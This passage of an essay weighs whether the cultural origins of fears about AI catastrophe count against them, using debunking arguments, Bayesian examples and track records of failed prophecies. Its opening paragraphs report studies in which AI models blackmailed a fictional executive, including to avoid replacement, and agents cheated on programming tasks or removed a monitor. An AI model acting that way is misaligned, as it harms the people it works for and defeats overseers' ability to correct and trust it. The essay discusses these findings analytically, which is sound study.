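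Anthropic's 2025 results allow a rough comparison between models with different training. DeepSeek had relied heavily on reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason, while GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model of that kind. The two models blackmailed Kyle almost equally often in the main scenario. When replacement was the only motive, R1 blackmailed him in 66 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in none. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning might encourage self-preservation, because the two models differ in many other ways, including their training text. To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the text and the rewards independently in otherwise identical models.

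Stories in the training text and rewards during training may explain different failures. If a model resorts to blackmail in a scenario that reads like a thriller, thrillers in its training text could well be part of the cause. An agent that cheats on a programming task or removes a monitor to match some example code is more likely to be doing what its training rewarded.

### A danger with a cultural cause

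Even if the cultural reply is correct about every one of these failures, and a model that had never been trained on text about rebellious machines would behave perfectly, the danger would have a cultural cause but would still be a danger. An executive whose email software threatens him is being blackmailed, whether the software learned the behaviour from Omohundro's writing or from Hollywood films. Anyone who makes this reply also accepts that the behaviour now occurs in machines, and so can no longer claim that the fear is only a projection.

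The remedy depends on whether training text or rewards are the main cause of bad behaviour. Developers can easily add better stories to the training text. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, about 1 per cent of extra text was enough, and it lowered the models' average scores on tests of general ability by only two to four points. The friendly robots of Japanese comics might make good training material, although the documents that worked explained why an AI had chosen to behave well, and most comics don't. If rewards are the main cause, better stories won't be enough, and developers will have to stop rewarding cheating that they can't see.

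None of these tests demonstrates an existential risk. The blackmail victims were fictional, the small models only answered questions, and OpenAI's agents took no lasting control of anything. Kutasov and colleagues write that models are not yet capable enough for blackmail tendencies to be catastrophic. The argument for existential risk requires a system that people can't stop, and so far people have stopped these systems.

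The four cases that OpenAI added to its page in mid-October had all happened in June. Forlini reports that the company didn't know about three of them until August or September.

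## Whether a cultural origin counts against a belief

A critic can accept that AI systems misbehave and still suspect that people take such incidents as signs of a coming catastrophe because their culture taught them to expect one. Even if the critic is right, it isn't obvious that this is a reason to trust the fear less.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a skin disease that can cause self-loathing, which some people have suggested explains his views on alienation. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to reject those views on medical grounds, because a critic has to find flaws in Marx's reasons for them.

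But some origins do matter. Someone who came to believe in AI risk by flipping a coin should give up the belief once they remember how they got it, because a coin flip isn't evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous.

Other causes of a belief are also good reasons for holding it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) opens with an example in which White believes that a man called Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The custom of giving that name to boys is purely cultural, but since most parents follow it, the name is good evidence. If parents gave it to girls just as often, it would not be evidence of the baby's sex. A belief can come from culture and still be well founded, as long as the culture responds to the facts.

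### The debunking argument

A debunking argument avoids the genetic fallacy by asking about that connection. It holds that a belief loses support if the process that produced it would have produced it whether or not it was true. Kahane sets out the general form, which in this case would be:

1. People believe that AI could cause a catastrophe because of their culture.
2. Their culture produces such beliefs whether or not they are true.
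3. So their belief is unjustified.

The first premise requires more than a cultural influence. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. A cause debunks a belief only if it explains the belief so completely that evidence and reasoning played no part. A film that only drew someone's attention to the problem wouldn't debunk their fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of mind is also hard for a debunker to explain, because his upbringing can't by itself account for both his early wish to speed AI up and his later fear of it.

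A belief adopted without good reason can also gain better support later. Someone might pick up the fear of AI catastrophe from *The Terminator*, look for reasons, find good ones and keep the belief because of them. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the wish to keep a belief determines which reasons seem good, though an observer may be unable to tell the two apart.

The second premise also needs care, because a belief should be judged by how the person actually reached it, not by how they might have reached it otherwise. In an example from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, a grandmother sees her grandson and concludes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was fine to spare her feelings, so she would have believed it either way. But she actually believes it because she can see him. In the same way, a person whose culture would have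 frightened them anyway may have reached their belief by going through the risk argument line by line.

Even a completely successful debunking argument shows only that certain people aren't justified in their belief. As Kahane stresses, it does nothing to show that the belief is false.

### A numerical example

Suppose a reader thinks the risk argument has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, then meets someone who believes it and comes from a culture full of disaster stories. To see how much the reader's estimate should change, imagine 1,000 such cases. The argument is sound in 100 of them and unsound in 900.

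If the culture turns people into believers 80 per cent of the time whether or not the argument is sound, the reader meets a believer in 80 of the 100 sound cases and 720 of the 900 unsound ones. Only 80 of those 800 believers are right, so the chance that the argument is sound is still 10 per cent. The person's belief is therefore not evidence for or against the argument.

Now suppose that people in this culture are slightly more likely to believe the argument if it is sound, 90 per cent of the time instead of 80. The reader meets 90 believers who are right and 720 who are wrong, and the chance rises to 90 ÷ 810, or about 11 per cent. In general, if *p* is the starting estimate, *a* the share of believers when the argument is sound and *b* the share when it isn't, then:

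new estimate = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table applies this formula to four imaginary cultures, starting from 10 per cent each time.

| Believers if the argument is sound | Believers if it is unsound | Estimate after meeting one believer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% |

The last row helps to explain why debunking can feel like evidence of safety. A reader who took the believer for a careful judge of arguments might have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 31 per cent. On learning that the culture produces believers whether or not the fear is justified, the reader should go back to 10. The estimate has fallen, but only to where it was before the reader met the believer.

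A doubter from a culture that readily believes in disaster is more informative than a believer. In the culture where 90 per cent believe in the sound cases and 80 per cent in the unsound ones, the reader would meet a doubter in 10 of the sound cases and 180 of the unsound ones, which would lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. By the same reasoning, a warning should count for more if it comes from a place where few people give one. The essay in the Chinese party journal Qiushi may therefore be better evidence than another essay from Berkeley, unless the party's political motives explain it.

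The number of believers matters only if they formed their views independently. In a culture where 90 per cent of people would believe in the danger if it were real and 80 per cent would believe in it if it were not, ten independent believers would raise an estimate of 10 per cent to about 27 per cent, and 20 would raise it to 54 per cent. If all 20 copied their opinion from the same person, they should count as one believer, and the estimate would rise only to 11 per cent.

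Professions can also select people who already agree. Kahane reports the philosopher Tim Mulgan's point about the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like. Most philosophers think the example proves that pleasure isn't all that matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of those students become philosophers. People unconvinced by the risk argument are similarly unlikely to attend a meeting on existential risk, so high risk estimates at such meetings partly reflect who chose to come.

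The percentages in these examples are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### The record of failed prophecies

The essay *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* gives a more substantial reason to care where the fear came from. Everyone who has predicted that the world would end by a date now past was wrong. If AI forecasts are predictions of the same kind, that record counts against them, and the forecasters need to explain how their predictions differ and why the difference is a reason to trust them.

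The essay argues that climate scientists have a record of accurate forecasts. One review covered 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly projected warming, and ten matched the observed rate. AI researchers, by contrast, have a history of broken promises. In a 1973 British report, the mathematician James Lighthill described widespread disappointment with the field's first 25 years. Japan's government put $850 million into its Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1981 and ended disappointingly in 1992. The author is 95 per cent sure that AI forecasts parallel religious ones, but is uncertain how much this should reduce their credibility.

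This argument from track records doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, since a method that has failed many times is a poor guide to the future. But the evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion. The climate models predicted temperatures, not the end of civilisation, so their success is much stronger evidence for the measured warming than for any apocalypse. The broken promises in AI were about how soon machines would be useful, so they are a reason to distrust predicted dates but have little bearing on whether a very capable machine would be safe.

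More recent forecasts have often underestimated AI's progress instead. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent, and the best system scored about 50. A critic who relied on AI's slow progress before 1992 would have to count results like this one too.

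Extinction also differs from other predicted disasters in that nobody could survive to record a correct prediction of it. Philosophers disagree about how much allowance to make for this. It can't excuse a prediction of extinction on a date that has already passed, and it doesn't apply to wars, famines and plagues, which leave survivors to check the forecasts.

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) examines the track record of secular warnings instead. He argues that Western people have expected technology to destroy civilisation since the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told parliament that aircraft would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations feared nuclear fallout, then mass starvation from overpopulation, then exhausted resources and pollution, then nuclear winter, and then global warming.

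Landau-Taylor sees the same sequence each time. Serious thinkers describe something that could destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then sketch, with careful caveats, how it might happen within a decade or two, and journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years without a catastrophe, the public loses interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the unjustified step is always the inference that a possible catastrophe will happen soon.

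This is a good reason to discount the amount of alarm in the newspapers. It is a weaker reason to discount the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Landau-Taylor says that each prediction deserves to be judged on its technical merits. His history also suggests that people came to expect catastrophe partly because of events. Industrial technology had been spreading for well over a century before the public began to fear that it would end civilisation, and the fear took hold only after machine guns and artillery had killed millions.

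### Which warnings belong together

The two track-record arguments conflict on climate change. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* presents climate forecasting as the great success that AI forecasts fail to match, whereas Palladium lists it among the failures. Both are partly right, because the planet has warmed much as the models projected, but popular claims that it would soon be uninhabitable went far beyond the science. A warning's track record depends on whether one counts the careful version or the popular one, and this also applies to warnings about AI.

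Nuclear war is just as hard to classify. Warnings about it follow the apocalyptic pattern, with a proud civilisation, a sudden fire and a small chance of rescue if people mend their ways. They haven't come true, but they describe what would happen in a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Landau-Taylor thinks the evidence has gone against nuclear winter. Other researchers still defend it, including a team led by Lili Xia, which estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

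Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warning, as the people of Nineveh did when Jonah preached. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and wealthy countries made factories clean up much of their pollution. Landau-Taylor rightly cites both as evidence that industrial society can solve such problems. But the solutions came after people had raised the alarm, so it would be odd to count these warnings as mistakes.

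Briggs (2022) chose a narrower category in *The AI messiah*. In the discussion under it, he described the category as claims that a godlike being may arrive soon, and that people will enjoy heaven on earth if they prepare correctly and perish if they don't. Such claims have almost always been false. He only wanted to point out how messianic the claim about AI sounds, not to persuade anyone that AI is safe.

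A commenter replied with warnings that would have sounded equally incredible at the time. In 1942 a physicist might have said that atomic weapons were coming and could threaten humanity's survival. In January 2020 a doctor might have said that a new disease would kill millions unless the authorities closed off a province at once. In 1519 an Aztec scout might have reported strangers in giant boats, two years before the empire fell. (The Spanish also had smallpox and many thousands of local allies on their side, so superior technology was only part of the reason.)

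The choice between these categories can matter more than anything in them. A simple rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next case will be a success as:

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

With 50 false prophecies and no true ones, this gives 1 ÷ 52, or about 2 per cent. Adding ten warnings of plagues, invasions and new weapons that proved correct raises the result to 11 ÷ 62, or about 18 per cent, although nothing about AI has changed. The commenter called this kind of dispute "base-rate tennis" and thought people would learn more from the details of each danger.

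A track record is most useful to someone who can't assess those details. A person who has heard many persuasive arguments for false conclusions is right to be wary of the next one, and could reasonably start from a low probability, such as 2 per cent. But they have to revise that estimate in light of specific evidence. Most new diseases don't become pandemics, for example, but by March 2020 that was no longer a good reason to ignore hospital admissions in northern Italy.

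### Calm can be cultural too

Critics who attribute the fear of AI to culture rarely ask whether culture also explains their own lack of fear. Kahane advises anyone who debunks an opponent's belief to check first that a similar influence didn't produce their own. His example is the philosopher Peter Singer, who suggests that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Friedrich Nietzsche would have replied that Singer's utilitarianism, with its concern for everyone's suffering, is also a leftover of Christian morality.

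The same reply applies to AI. If Löwith was right, against Blumenberg, that belief in progress is secularized Christian eschatology, then confidence that technology will turn out well has the same origin as the fear that it won't. Philip Ball thinks that alarm is good publicity for AI companies, but reassurance is also good for business, because few customers want an assistant that might blackmail them. Governments that count on AI for economic growth or military strength, American and Chinese alike, have a reason to call warnings exaggerated. Stories about friendly robots, such as *Astro Boy*, could also calm people.

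Syed Mustafa Ali's theory of white anxiety can also be reversed. Someone could argue that people who have been dominant for centuries can't imagine losing control, whereas the descendants of conquered peoples can.

None of these explanations of calm has better evidence than the explanations of fear. *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that people can think of a bias for either side of almost any issue. Support for a moon base might come from science fiction or from companies that want the contracts, and opposition from a dislike of technology or a fondness for green hills. People also tend to notice only the biases that work against their own side. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines how often people can rationally keep a disputed belief by attributing bias to their opponents.

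This doesn't mean the biases cancel out, because one may be much larger than the other. *Caution On Bias Arguments* allows that raising a bias is fair if the bias is surprising, if someone can put a number on it, or if a less biased source is available. Pointing out to Westerners that they are Western doesn't surprise them or show how large their bias is. But learning that an AI company paid for a study of its own model's safety would be useful, because a reader could look for a study by someone else.

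### Mogi's reply and its limit

In *AI doomerism might actually be a form of end-of-history illusion* (August 2023), the Japanese neuroscientist Ken Mogi responded to suggestions that people who fear AI tend to come from a particular part of the religious spectrum. He doubted that this was accurate and thought it inappropriate to link the fear to religion. He wrote that culture in a broad sense might influence such ideas, but that once someone has formulated them rigorously, "everything would eventually boil down to logic and empirical evidence".

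Mogi's reply is more telling because he doesn't share the fear and so has no stake in defending it. He suspects that it comes from a different bias, the end-of-history illusion. In psychology, this is people's tendency to think that they have changed a great deal in the past but will change little in future. Mogi uses the term more loosely, for the feeling that humanity's story is nearly over. He is confident that life will go on "with or without humans as we know it", but that would do little to reassure people who worry about what happens to humans.

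He has therefore offered a debunking explanation of his own, right after asking for pure logic. It has the same weakness as the others, since AI could be dangerous even if people are prone to this illusion.

His main point is right about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which a reader in Osaka can check as well as one in Oxford. But each reader still has to judge how likely the premises are, and Kahane observes that debunking has most force where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. Palladium makes the same complaint about forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive, arguing that the graphs and calculations are often based just on a shared feeling among experts that it will be soon.

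Culture may also affect which version of the danger people prepare for. Another suggestion in the discussion under *The AI messiah* was that AI might be a real worry that people have fitted to the familiar form of a messianic prophecy. People would then focus more on a single superintelligence that arrives suddenly. They would focus less on many AI systems gradually taking over the economy, which makes a worse story but is not less likely for that reason.

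Setting priorities also takes judgement. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 10 per cent for AI and 0.1 per cent for climate change. If religious stories had inflated his AI figure tenfold, the corrected figure would be 1 per cent, still ten times his figure for climate change. The bias would have to be more than a hundredfold to reverse his ranking. A critic could reply that both figures are too uncertain to compare this way, and that climate change deserves money for the harm it does short of extinction.

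People can at least look for such biases in themselves. *Caution On Bias Arguments* gives the example of its author, who suspected that unpleasant encounters with communists had prejudiced him against communism, and so read more communist books, looking for the best arguments in them. Someone who grew up on *The Terminator* could likewise look for the best arguments in Gallow's and Thorstad's objections, and someone who grew up on *Astro Boy* could do the same with Omohundro's work.
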